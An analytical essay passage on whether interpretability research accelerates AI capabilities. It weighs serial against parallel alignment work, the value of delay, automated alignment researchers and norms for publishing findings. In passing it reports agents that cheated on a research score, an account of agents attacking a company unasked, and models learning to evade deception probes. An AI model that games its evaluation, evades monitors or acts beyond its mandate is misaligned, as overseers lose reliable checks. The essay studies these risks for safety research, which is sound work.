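More recent cases nearly meet the challenge. StreamingLLM makes models cheaper to run but no more accurate, clipped softmax's creators tested it only on small models, and Alibaba's team explained its gate only after finding that it worked. So the claim was nearly right in 2023 if it meant that interpretability had rarely been decisive for the accuracy of leading models, and these cases don't refute it. But if capabilities include running costs, "pretty much zero" is too low.

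### Gains that leave no public trace

Research can take decades to find a use, which makes the published record harder to interpret. Associative recall goes back to memory research in 1969, and the H3 team used it to design a language model in 2022. A citation study of the original work would have missed this even after forty years. Mosbach and colleagues analysed papers published up to 2024, and they acknowledge that their results can't show the effects of more recent interpretability research.

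Rare, large effects are also easy to miss. If one finding in 200 leads to a major capability gain, someone who examines 50 findings at random has a 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, chance of seeing none. The researchers chose citation measures that prevent a few famous papers from dominating the results, which is sensible for comparing typical papers but makes exceptional ones even easier to miss.

Interpretability could also increase the use of AI without changing any benchmark score. As Amodei points out, the law requires lenders to be able to explain some decisions, such as mortgage assessments, so they can't use opaque models for them. If a bank could explain a model's decisions, it could start paying for it even if the model were no more capable than before, and the developer could spend the revenue on training a stronger one. People who favour the before-and-after test accept that safer models sell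 better, but expect this to speed up AI much less than direct work on capabilities.

The largest gap in the evidence is probably inside AI companies. A company has a commercial reason to keep a method secret if it uses a probe to improve training, but it has a reason to tell the public when it catches misuse with one. The published record may therefore understate capability gains more than safety gains, although companies may also keep quiet about audits that went badly. To measure these gains, a company could log which changes to a model came from interpretability results, retrain smaller versions without those changes, and let an outside auditor compare the scores.

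## Weighing a research gain against lost time

Suppose a company did keep such a log, and it showed that a year of interpretability research had made audits much more reliable but had also brought the next model forward by a week. Somebody would still have to decide whether the better audits were worth the lost week. Many researchers would say yes, as long as the work advanced alignment more than capabilities. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that this reasoning usually fails, because the gain and the loss are different kinds of thing.

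### A thousand person-years

Some research finishes sooner when more people work on it. Soares calls this parallelizable. Other research is serial, which means that each step depends on the one before, so it takes calendar time no matter how many people join. To show how the two interact, he imagined that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years:

- 900 of them are parallelizable, in chunks of five years. It would take 180 people five years to finish them. More realistically, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
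- The other 100 form four strands that each take 25 years. Different people can work on the four strands at once, but nobody can finish any strand in less than 25 years.

If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. Suppose some of their work brings AGI forward by two years but lets them complete all 900 parallelizable person-years. When AGI arrives in year 24, they have done 900 + 4 × 24 = 996 of the 1,000 person-years. Each of the four strands still needs another year, so nobody knows how to align the system.

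Anyone counting person-years would have called that a good trade. Soares thinks people who claim two units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress are usually making trades of this kind. He expects the world to have a few years at most once something close to AGI exists. A lot of money and talent would go into alignment at that point, but he doubts this would help enough. In his reading of the history of mathematics and physics, researchers often build a field around slightly wrong concepts, and a new generation has to grow up with those concepts before anyone can replace them. A field that needs three such rounds won't complete them in five years, however large it is.

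### Which kind of work is interpretability?

Soares's clearest example of parallelizable work is studying an artificial mind that already exists. With good enough tools for looking inside it, he argues, many people could work together to find out what it was thinking and how, though he doubts they would get that far in practice. His clearest example of serial work is developing a theory of minds or of optimization. As a rule of thumb, he considers work more parallelizable the closer it is to observing how today's systems behave.

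By that rule, running audits or training probes for many different behaviours is mostly parallelizable. But one reader replied that parts of interpretability are serial, since somebody first has to find a good way to interpret transformers at all. Amodei's history in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) supports this reply. Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, but superposition blocked their progress until they and others tried sparse autoencoders. They could trace how features combine into circuits only after that, so a larger team in 2021 could not have started with the circuits.

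Once a research step is complete, much of the work that follows can proceed in parallel. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and used an AI system to label them. In 2025, Amodei also encouraged newcomers to join the field because the results on circuits had "opened up many directions in parallel".

The serial part of interpretability may also be the part most likely to advance capabilities, since it includes the foundational insights that most worried Hobbhahn and Chan. A researcher who follows Soares in valuing serial progress would therefore tend to favor the findings most likely to speed up AI.

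A participant in a later discussion noted that Soares and MIRI had broadly supported interpretability. Soares was more enthusiastic about agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason, even though it might also advance capabilities. He thought its progress was more serial, its researchers were less likely to publish a dangerous result, and other machine-learning researchers were less likely to notice if they did. But he warned that if unusual research shortens timelines at all, it is more likely to shorten them a lot.

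### The price of a day

In Soares's example, losing eleven months does no harm and losing thirteen is fatal. Nobody knows either date that precisely, so a realistic estimate has to spread the danger out. Let slack be the time left before powerful AI arrives minus the serial time that alignment still needs. Alignment succeeds if slack is zero or more. If a project brings powerful AI forward by a time d, success turns into failure only in cases where slack was between zero and d. For a short time, this gives:

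loss in chance of success ≈ f × d

Here f is the chance, per year of slack, that researchers would have finished only just in time. If f is 4% per year, losing one day lowers their chance of finishing in time by 4% / 365, or about 0.011 percentage points, which is roughly one chance in 9,000.

The 4% is invented, but it would follow from a simple set of beliefs. Suppose someone's uncertainty about slack follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. The harm from losing a day then depends on where the curve is centered.

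| Expected slack | Chance of success | Cost of one lost day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years to spare | 97.7% | 0.0015 points |
| None | 50% | 0.011 points |
| 20 years too few | 2.3% | 0.0015 points |

Time matters most when the odds of success are close to even. Someone who thinks alignment is almost certain to fail should mind a lost day about seven times less than someone who thinks the odds are even, yet the most pessimistic critics of capabilities research often object most strongly to losing time.

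The same formula applies to research that shortens the longest serial strand. If the research saves d days of necessary work, it raises the chance of success by f × d. Since f appears in both the gain and the loss, a researcher doesn't need to estimate it, only to judge whether the project takes more days off the remaining work than off the time available.

Parallelizable research shortens the total time only if it would otherwise finish last, which could happen if the field stayed small. In Soares's example, the serial strands take 25 years, and 36 people who all did the job correctly would finish the 900 person-years of parallelizable work in the same time. With only 18 such people, that work would take 50 years, and alignment would need extra parallelizable work to finish sooner.

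### Good on net and still the worse choice

Once we put a value on lost time, we can compare projects. All the figures below are invented. Project A might study how models store information, which would improve audits but also help developers train models more cheaply. Project B might test whether audits still work on models that have learned to hide their objectives.

| | Project A | Project B |
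|---|---|---|
| Gain in chance of success | 0.030 points | 0.012 points |
| Time by which it brings powerful AI forward | 1 day | None |
| Cost of the lost time | 0.011 points | 0 |
| Researcher-years needed | 2 | 1 |
| Net gain per researcher-year | 0.0095 points | 0.012 points |

Project A does more good than harm. It would break even only if it brought powerful AI forward by 2.7 days (0.030 / 0.011). But two researcher-years spent on projects like B would yield 0.024 points, compared with 0.019 for A. To match that, A would have to bring powerful AI forward by no more than about 13 hours.

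The answer could change if a rival team was about to make the same discovery as A. Suppose the rival's publication would have caused 80% of the acceleration anyway. Project A would then be responsible for only 0.0022 points of harm, and its net gain would rise to (0.030 − 0.0022) / 2 = 0.0139 points per researcher-year, more than B's.

This assumes that the rival would not have improved audits. If the rival's paper would also have supplied 80% of the safety gain, A adds only 0.006 points of benefit, and its net gain falls to (0.006 − 0.0022) / 2 = 0.0019. So researchers can't excuse a risky project just because somebody else would have done it. They also need to consider who would have done it, because a capabilities team might have found the cheaper training method by trial and error without learning anything useful for audits, while another interpretability team would probably have found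 the method and improved audits too.

It is hard to estimate how much sooner an efficiency gain at one company would bring powerful AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate for a related case, using a model from the AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland works. In that model of how AI development might speed up, delaying a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by six weeks while other research continues pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If the effect were the same in reverse, a finding that saved a developer six weeks on one run would subtract roughly 0.02 to 0.03 points, about as much as project A gains.

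### What the calculation leaves out

When Soares published his model, one reader replied that nearly every action affects AI timelines somewhat, and that its other effects are often much larger. The reader was more concerned with the period between people understanding the basic shape of AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence, and guessed that doubling it might improve the future by 0.5 to 1%. If we treat that as a gain of 0.5 to 1 percentage points in the chance of success, it would justify losing 46 to 91 days at our assumed rate. Keeping real systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen the period, because there would be less room for a sudden jump. Another reader asked why capabilities work by safety-minded people would lengthen the period instead of bringing both ends forward equally, which would gain nothing.

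An essay on technology policy, *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, gives three ways delay may help: protective technology arrives first, the dangerous technology arrives in smaller steps, or society gets more time to develop norms and institutions. The value assigned to a day of delay covers only the first. Smaller steps give people warnings and give researchers more time to work once they know roughly what the technology will look like. In principle, speeding up only the early steps could therefore do good. The essay suggests such cases will probably be rare and urges anyone relying on this argument to take the risks seriously.

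The length of the serial strands is even less certain. One reader pointed out that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, and engineering sped up greatly in wartime when many more people worked on it. The reply was that engineers need a well-defined problem, and nobody yet knew what aligning an AGI would involve, even in principle. Another reader thought researchers might not need a complete theory. They might develop a craft that works on current models, use those models to improve it, and stay slightly ahead of each new generation.

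Capabilities research may also include work that must be done in sequence. If it does, interpretability tools that help thousands of engineers find bugs faster might not bring powerful AI much closer, because they would speed up only the work that can be done in parallel. The reader who suggested this guessed that Soares saw few years of such sequential work left in building AGI. If developers mainly need to scale up what they already have, almost any saving could make AGI arrive sooner.

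Developers may also use a safety gain to move faster. Suppose a new audit halves the risk of releasing a model, at a company that was willing to accept the original risk. The company could keep its schedule and have the lower risk, or it could shorten other tests until the risk returns to its original level. If companies use half of every safety gain this way, project A's benefit falls to 0.015 points, while its harm remains 0.011. Its net gain per researcher-year drops to 0.002, compared with 0.006 for B. Project A loses more because moving faster reduces its benefit but not its harm.

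Companies have a commercial reason to do this. In his 2025 essay, Amodei said that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations for decisions, and told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company is best placed to pull others towards safer practices, but acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field, which creates a tension in Anthropic's strategy.

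### An extra year or two

Amodei described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. In 2025, he bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years, like an MRI scan for AI. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Taken literally, those forecasts mean that reliable interpretability could arrive up to nine years after such AI. Anthropic had the more ambitious goal of getting interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

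His main proposal was to speed up interpretability, but he also wanted to use any lead the United States might gain over China. He thought well-enforced export controls on chips could create a lead of one or two years, and that the country could spend some of it on interpretability before building the most powerful AI. The extra time would be decisive only if interpretability was already close to working, not if it needed the full ten years.

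By September 2026, Amodei wanted companies to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to help build its successors, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He believed that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he listed interpretability among the things that would benefit.

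At the assumed 4% per year, one or two years would be worth 4 to 8 points, or 133 to 267 times the gain from project A before subtracting the loss A causes. On these numbers, changing the pace of the whole industry matters far more than any ordinary interpretability project, and a researcher who could contribute even slightly to a successful slowdown might do more good that way.

Amodei thinks earlier delays would have been worth less. When people called for a pause in 2023, he asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Some interpretability results support him, such as those on whether models privately suspect they are being tested, which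 researchers could not have studied before models were capable of suspecting it.

If he is right, some serial strands can't begin until models reach a certain level. Suppose a strand takes three years and needs models that will exist four years before powerful AI. If both dates move forward by a year, that strand still has four years, but any theory that researchers could already be working on loses a year. Capabilities research helps the strand only if it brings the useful models forward by more than the dangerous ones. Soares considered a version of this argument in which a capabilities researcher promises to stop at the brink and study the dangerous system. He answered that the world would probably not pause for long, partly because several groups would discover the same things and companies would fail to keep secrets.

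Amodei still opposes a complete stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. In November 2026 he proposed laws that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day wait. If applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

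Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. He doesn't believe the United States has a large enough lead to wait that long on its own, so he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement.

### Can cheap AI labour replace calendar time?

If AI systems can do alignment research, companies could buy thousands of researcher-years of work in a few months, which would make Soares's 900 parallelizable person-years much easier to get. But his four strands would take less time only if AI also completed each step faster.

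Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an early test of such labour. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can teach a stronger one, a problem that resembles supervising an AI smarter than its overseers. The score was the fraction of the performance gap between the two models that this training recovered. Two human researchers spent seven days refining earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after five more days, during which they did 800 hours of research for about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which they had not worked on.

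When Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. The agents had tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given, and some cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer.

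A larger experiment followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten problems in small models, including deception, flattery and made-up claims. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly reduced scores on three capability benchmarks. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

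The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people received $150. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it look better than it would on a repeat. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

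Interpretability made a small contribution to these results. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and Anthropic says Claude used steering to produce cleaner examples. If AI agents can pick up steering from the literature and apply it within hours, interpretability findings will spread faster than they did when a person had to read and adapt each one, and agents working on capabilities could apply them just as quickly.

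The experiment also shortened a loop that is partly serial. Chen and colleagues point out that people are slow to propose a method, run it and check whether it works elsewhere, and each attempt can depend on the last. Agents that complete this loop overnight save calendar time. But in both experiments, people had already chosen the score. The agents didn't have to work out what deception is inside a model, or whether a benchmark for deception measures the right thing. Those questions are closer to what Soares meant by serial work.

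Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) give reasons to think this bottleneck will be hard to remove. Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and adjust, but alignment researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves. They rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and probes, and somebody has to judge what it implies. If people judge this research badly, agents trained on their approval will make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

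More experiments won't necessarily fix this, because their errors may be related. Suppose five tests each miss a misaligned model one time in five. If the errors are independent, all five miss it 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the tests share a false assumption that makes them all fail, the chance that all five miss it rises to about 5%. Adding more tests based on the same assumption would not reduce that 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be especially prone to shared errors, since the agents may have the same weights and training data.

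Whether AI labour helps then depends on how much of each kind of research it can speed up. Suppose that AI makes automated tasks ten times as fast, starting from Soares's 25 years of serial alignment work and 26 years until AGI. If people still have to do 20% of each step in alignment, the alignment work takes 25 × (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) = 7 years. If they have to do only 5% of capabilities research, AGI arrives in 26 × (0.05 + 0.95 / 10) = 3.8 years. Alignment would then finish more than three years after AGI instead of one year before it, despite being much faster. If people had to do only 5% of alignment as well, it would finish less than two months before AGI.

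The shares are invented, but the evidence so far suggests that alignment's share is larger, since agents do best where success is easy to measure. Cheap AI labour will therefore probably make serial time scarcer, even as it shortens many individual steps. It also changes which interpretability projects are worth the risk. Another method for reducing a known problem is now cheap to find, because agents can search for one at $4 an hour. A reliable way to tell whether their solution changed the model's aims or only its test scores would be worth far more, because without it people would have to use scarce calendar time to find out.

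## Choosing projects and deciding what to publish

A researcher who decides a project is worth the risk can still influence who sees the results. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan recommended differential publishing, in which researchers publish low-risk work widely but at first share work that could greatly advance capabilities with only a few trusted people and organizations. If this works, it preserves much of a project's benefit to alignment and avoids much of its harm.

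### From a private document to a conference

Hobbhahn and Chan start with the reasons to publish. Alignment is probably hard enough that many people will have to combine different approaches, and only a small circle can build on unpublished work. Researchers also check their results more carefully when they know strangers will read them. Publication helps newcomers get noticed and draws other machine-learning researchers into the field. James Payor objected to seeking prestige this way. He argued that much of it would come from people who work on capabilities, and that they will give the most prestige to whatever helps them go faster.

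"Publishing" covers several options, which Hobbhahn and Chan list in order of effort and readership:

1. The researcher sends a document to a few people who would benefit from it and can keep it confidential.
2. The researcher posts it on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical work. Anyone can read it there, but probably no other public venue has such a high proportion of readers who care about alignment.
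3. The researcher puts a paper on a preprint server, which academics usually expect before they treat something as research.
4. The researcher submits it to a major conference, which brings academic reputation and the widest, most mixed readership.

The order isn't reliable, because a post can go viral. Neel Nanda's study of how a network learned modular addition spread among academics after his Twitter thread about it became popular.

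Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group of people working on similar topics, so sharing a result more widely adds less of that benefit. Suppose a forum post reaches 40 of the 50 alignment researchers who could use a result, along with 100 capabilities researchers. A conference paper might reach the other 10, but also 2,000 more capabilities researchers.

The risk of publishing depends on the kind of finding. Hobbhahn and Chan rank foundational insights as the riskiest, followed by detection methods such as probes. They see very little risk in further evidence for something already known, such as one more circuit.

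They also warn that five harmless minor papers are weak evidence that a major one will be harmless. Suppose a researcher is evenly split between two views. On the first, interpretability papers never do serious harm. On the second, a minor paper has a 1% chance of doing so and a foundational one has a 20% chance. Five harmless minor papers are certain on the first view and 95% likely on the second (0.99⁵), so the researcher's belief in the second should fall only from 50% to about 49%. The foundational paper's estimated risk of serious harm is still almost 10%.

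### Research closure

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) argued for research closure, which means sharing findings only within a group that has agreed not to use them for capabilities. He supported interpretability and did not want to close all of it, but he encouraged researchers to keep their work private if it gave them an understanding of AI that could significantly advance capabilities. He hoped for a network across organizations whose members would share freely with one another.

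Soares expected that the field would need to restrict what it publishes before it had made AI safe. He argued that if researchers ever understand models well enough to make a real difference, they will find serious capability improvements first. He guessed that they weren't yet close to such insights. He also conceded that restricting publication has real drawbacks for research and would hinder the field's growth, which he considered important. He thought it much more urgent to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

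Soares's proposal differs from differential publishing mainly in how long the restriction lasts. Hobbhahn and Chan describe circulating work to a limited audience first. In a statement for their post, Soares said he would ideally keep the community from using its findings for capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use them wisely, which could take decades.

A commenter on Soares's post thought he underestimated the harm of not publishing because he pictured progress as a series of insights. Interpretability also produces software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, anyone could easily look inside their models. Assuming each lost year lowers the chance of success by 4 percentage points, those tools would have to raise it by more than 2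 points to make up for the six months. This seems possible for tools that people use in audits, but much less likely for a paper about a general mechanism, which doesn't need thousands of users to improve it.

Private ways of sharing research also take time to set up. In his statement for Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Lucius Bushnaq worried that researchers who waited until they needed secure ways to collaborate would lose time building them near the end. One person who replied to Soares wanted somebody to start testing such arrangements immediately, including a list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet.

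### Project before venue

Nanda also contributed a statement to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, in which he treated publication as secondary. He thought that if publishing a result would do net harm, the researcher should probably have chosen a project with a clearer benefit to alignment. He cared more about what researchers in the field work on and admire. He wanted the field to be large and open, with many academics, including some excited about capabilities. That meant accepting that "do no harm" was too high a standard. Researchers were still bad at interpretability, and he thought secrecy or paralysis would keep them that way.

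Nanda did suggest that researchers ask, before publishing, whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without helping anyone understand models. He considered less direct effects, such as someone later building on a fundamental insight, too hard to predict and too paralysing to worry about. His check would flag a trick that only saves compute. It probably wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from publishing its study of induction heads, because the study taught people a great deal about transformers, even though he named induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concerned him.

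In 2023, Nanda said he would be sad to see a field whose goal was to "make a number go up". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that his team at Google DeepMind now relies on measurable tasks. These tasks are supposed to stand in for specific safety goals, so the team's work is closer to targeted research than to what he feared.

Stephen Casper similarly thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it at all, because other people may misuse or copy it. He allowed for exceptions, such as helping more cautious developers stay competitive, but wanted that work done by people who wouldn't profit from it. This would rule out most employees who own shares in an AI company.

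Choosing projects well won't prevent every hard decision about publishing, because researchers sometimes find things they weren't looking for. Differential publishing and closure are most useful for those unexpected findings. If a researcher can foresee at the start that the results will have to stay secret, Casper's advice is usually better.

Nanda thought that people new to the field worried far too much about causing harm, and Hobbhahn and Chan agreed that a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to cause much. A beginner who still sees a specific danger can ask a more experienced researcher.

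Participants in the discussion disagreed about how much these norms matter. One guessed that they could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, and so raise or lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. Another agreed that the effects could be substantial but thought the proposed caution would do more harm than good, because it would also slow interpretability, and favoured acting on specific evidence instead. A physicist who realizes that a result could help build a bomb may have good reason to withhold it, but withholding physics in general because it might someday be useful for bombs would achieve almost nothing.

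### What organizations do

The *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI alignment company, sets strict rules for sharing research. It defines the infohazards the company cares about as information that would bring AGI closer if it spread, and it classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, and only named groups may know about a private one. New technical projects start as secret if they could conceivably advance capabilities. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

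The policy treats any code, technique or theory that speeds up network training as hazardous by default. Staff are not even allowed to reveal that the company is interested in a faster technique someone else has published, since this would draw attention to the technique.

Conjecture also limits access within the company, because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. With 99% reliability it is 74%. Soares's network would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it had 200 members who were each 99% reliable and all knew everything, the chance of no leak would be about 13%. Such a network might delay the spread of a finding, but it would need smaller groups inside it to keep anything secret for long.

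The company accepts that this has drawbacks. It says that sharing information makes people better at alignment research, and that secrecy can emotionally strain staff whose friends are mostly colleagues.

Goodfire released a detailed account of its hallucination experiment but is withholding other techniques for using interpretability during training. Thomas McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that the company has both safety and commercial reasons for this. The safety reason is to keep "a line of retreat", because if Goodfire discovered that a method was dangerous after publishing everything except the final step, it would have no way to back out. McGrath said he was being more secretive than he found comfortable as a scientist. Either reason could lead Goodfire to withhold a technique, so outsiders can't tell which one applied in a particular case.

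The known restrictions at Google DeepMind are commercial. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers about generative AI (recounted in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, 2025, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*). The new process made it especially hard to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

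A rule like this overlaps only partly with differential publishing. Both would delay a paper on cheaper training. But they differ on evidence that a company's own model deceives people, because outside safety researchers need that evidence and it also exposes a weakness in the product. DeepMind's interpretability team still publishes. In 2026, it reported how often its experimental probes for Gemini missed cyberattacks, even though the result was unflattering to the product.

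In 2023, after a reader asked about Hyena, Chris Olah explained that Anthropic decides what to publish case by case and treats no research area as automatically safe. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases through a formal review. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what passes. Later, a critic noted that Anthropic had made no general commitment to publish its safety research, and someone replied that they had heard the company was short of people qualified to review it. If so, some harmless work may stay private because no qualified reviewer has time to approve it. Anthropic's interpretability researchers still publish major methods, including natural language autoencoders in 2026.

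### Secrecy inside a frontier lab

If an interpretability team at a frontier lab keeps a finding inside the company, outside safety researchers can't check it or build on it, but the lab's own capabilities researchers can still use it, and few people are better equipped to do so. For example, a six-month embargo designed to keep Google's competitors from using a result doesn't stop Google from using it in Gemini during that time.

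A company could have a strong financial incentive to share interpretability findings with its capabilities teams. Suppose an interpretability team finds a way to save 3% of training compute at a company that spends $1 billion a year on training. The method would be worth $30 million a year and might take only a few sentences to explain. The company would have to give up that money to keep the method from its capabilities teams. Amodei has said that Anthropic will look for commercial advantages in interpretability, so a general promise to withhold such findings seems unlikely.

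Confidential knowledge also moves when people change jobs. Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI talent, found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, as Nolan reports. Departing staff may honour their confidentiality agreements, but they still know which ideas worked. Zeki's researchers think stricter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists, so secrecy could contribute to these departures.

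Internal secrecy still limits the damage somewhat, because only one company gains an advantage. That might even be good if the company is more careful than its rivals. But research closure also requires a promise not to use the findings for capabilities. To come close to that, a lab would need information barriers like Conjecture's between its interpretability and capabilities teams, and some way for outsiders to check that they work.

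### A new probe for deception

Suppose a researcher plans to develop a probe that detects when a model is deceiving its user. The project addresses a safety question, and probes rarely suggest new architectures. They are also easy for others to adopt. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called them simple and boring but said they work. The researcher should go ahead, and would normally publish the method and its error rates so that other teams can use it and find its flaws.

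The main danger is that developers might train their models against the published probe and spoil it as a held-out check. Hobbhahn and Chan call this leaking the alignment test set. The researcher could keep some test examples private and give independent auditors a second probe, trained on different data, that developers never see. The second probe would be of little use if training against the first also taught models to evade it, so the researcher should test for that before relying on it.

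Evidence that models quickly learn to evade the probe would change what the researcher should publish. McGrath described experiments by the research organization FAR.AI in which models learned to evade a probe when training adjusted them directly through it. A warning about this failure is worth publishing even if the probe stays private, since developers could otherwise cause it unknowingly. Goodfire's founders advise against using their training techniques to reduce deception for now. If the probe were the only tool that caught a dangerous kind of deception, and developers seemed likely to train against it, the researcher should give it to auditors and delay wider release.

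The decision would also change if the probe mainly detected whether an answer was correct. It would then be less useful for catching lies and more valuable to capabilities teams, who could use it as an easily computed reward for accuracy.

### A general theory of how features are stored

A theory of superposition is a much harder case because it could let auditors read features throughout a network but could also make transformers far cheaper. Nanda thought understanding superposition was well worth the risk.

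Before starting, the researcher should name the audit that the theory would improve and compare the project's expected benefit per year of work with that of safer projects. If the audit needs only a better way to label features, a narrower project would be enough. If it needs the theory, the researcher should agree with collaborators in advance on who will see early results and what kind of finding would stop them from publishing. People find it harder to agree on such limits once they have something exciting to announce.

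A sparse coding scheme that helps people read existing models is safer to publish than a finding developers could use to store features more efficiently. The researcher could check for the second kind of result by training a few very small models based on the theory. But this is itself a capabilities experiment, so it should stay small and private. If these models were clearly more efficient than standard ones, and the advantage persisted as they grew, that would be a strong reason not to publish. If they were no more efficient, the case for publishing would be stronger but not conclusive, because a way to apply the theory might take years to find.

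The decision also depends on how close other people are to the same theory. Academics already study superposition in public, including the team that used it to explain why larger models make fewer errors. If they are only a few months away, secrecy would gain little time, but if nobody is close, the researcher has more reason to be careful. The benefit of openness may also shrink as the theory nears completion. One participant in the 2023 discussion asked whether to publish a tool that could explain an entire network. Another thought the answer was unclear, because the main reason to publish interpretability research is to speed up interpretability, and such a tool would leave little interpretability work to speed up.

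### A diagnosis of wasted computation

Now suppose the researcher wants to find out which parts of a language model do nothing useful, so that developers can remove them. Any developer could use the answer to make a cheaper model. The project would fail Nanda's check if it revealed little else about how the model works, and Conjecture would presume it hazardous if it made training faster. Companies already have good reason to fund this research, as the work on attention sinks and outliers showed, so a safety researcher should normally choose a different project.

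A specific safety need could reverse that decision. Parts of a model that look idle may have a hidden use, as when DINOv2 stored information about the whole image in patches of plain background. Auditors would need to know if a language model did some of its reasoning in places they ignored. The project should then try to read that computation instead of removing it, and the researcher could publish the reading method without measuring how much compute a developer might save.

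Repeating a saving that other teams have already published does little harm or good. An independent researcher who comes across a new saving by accident can leave it out of the paper, but an employee of a frontier lab may not be free to keep it from colleagues, and so has a stronger reason not to start the project.
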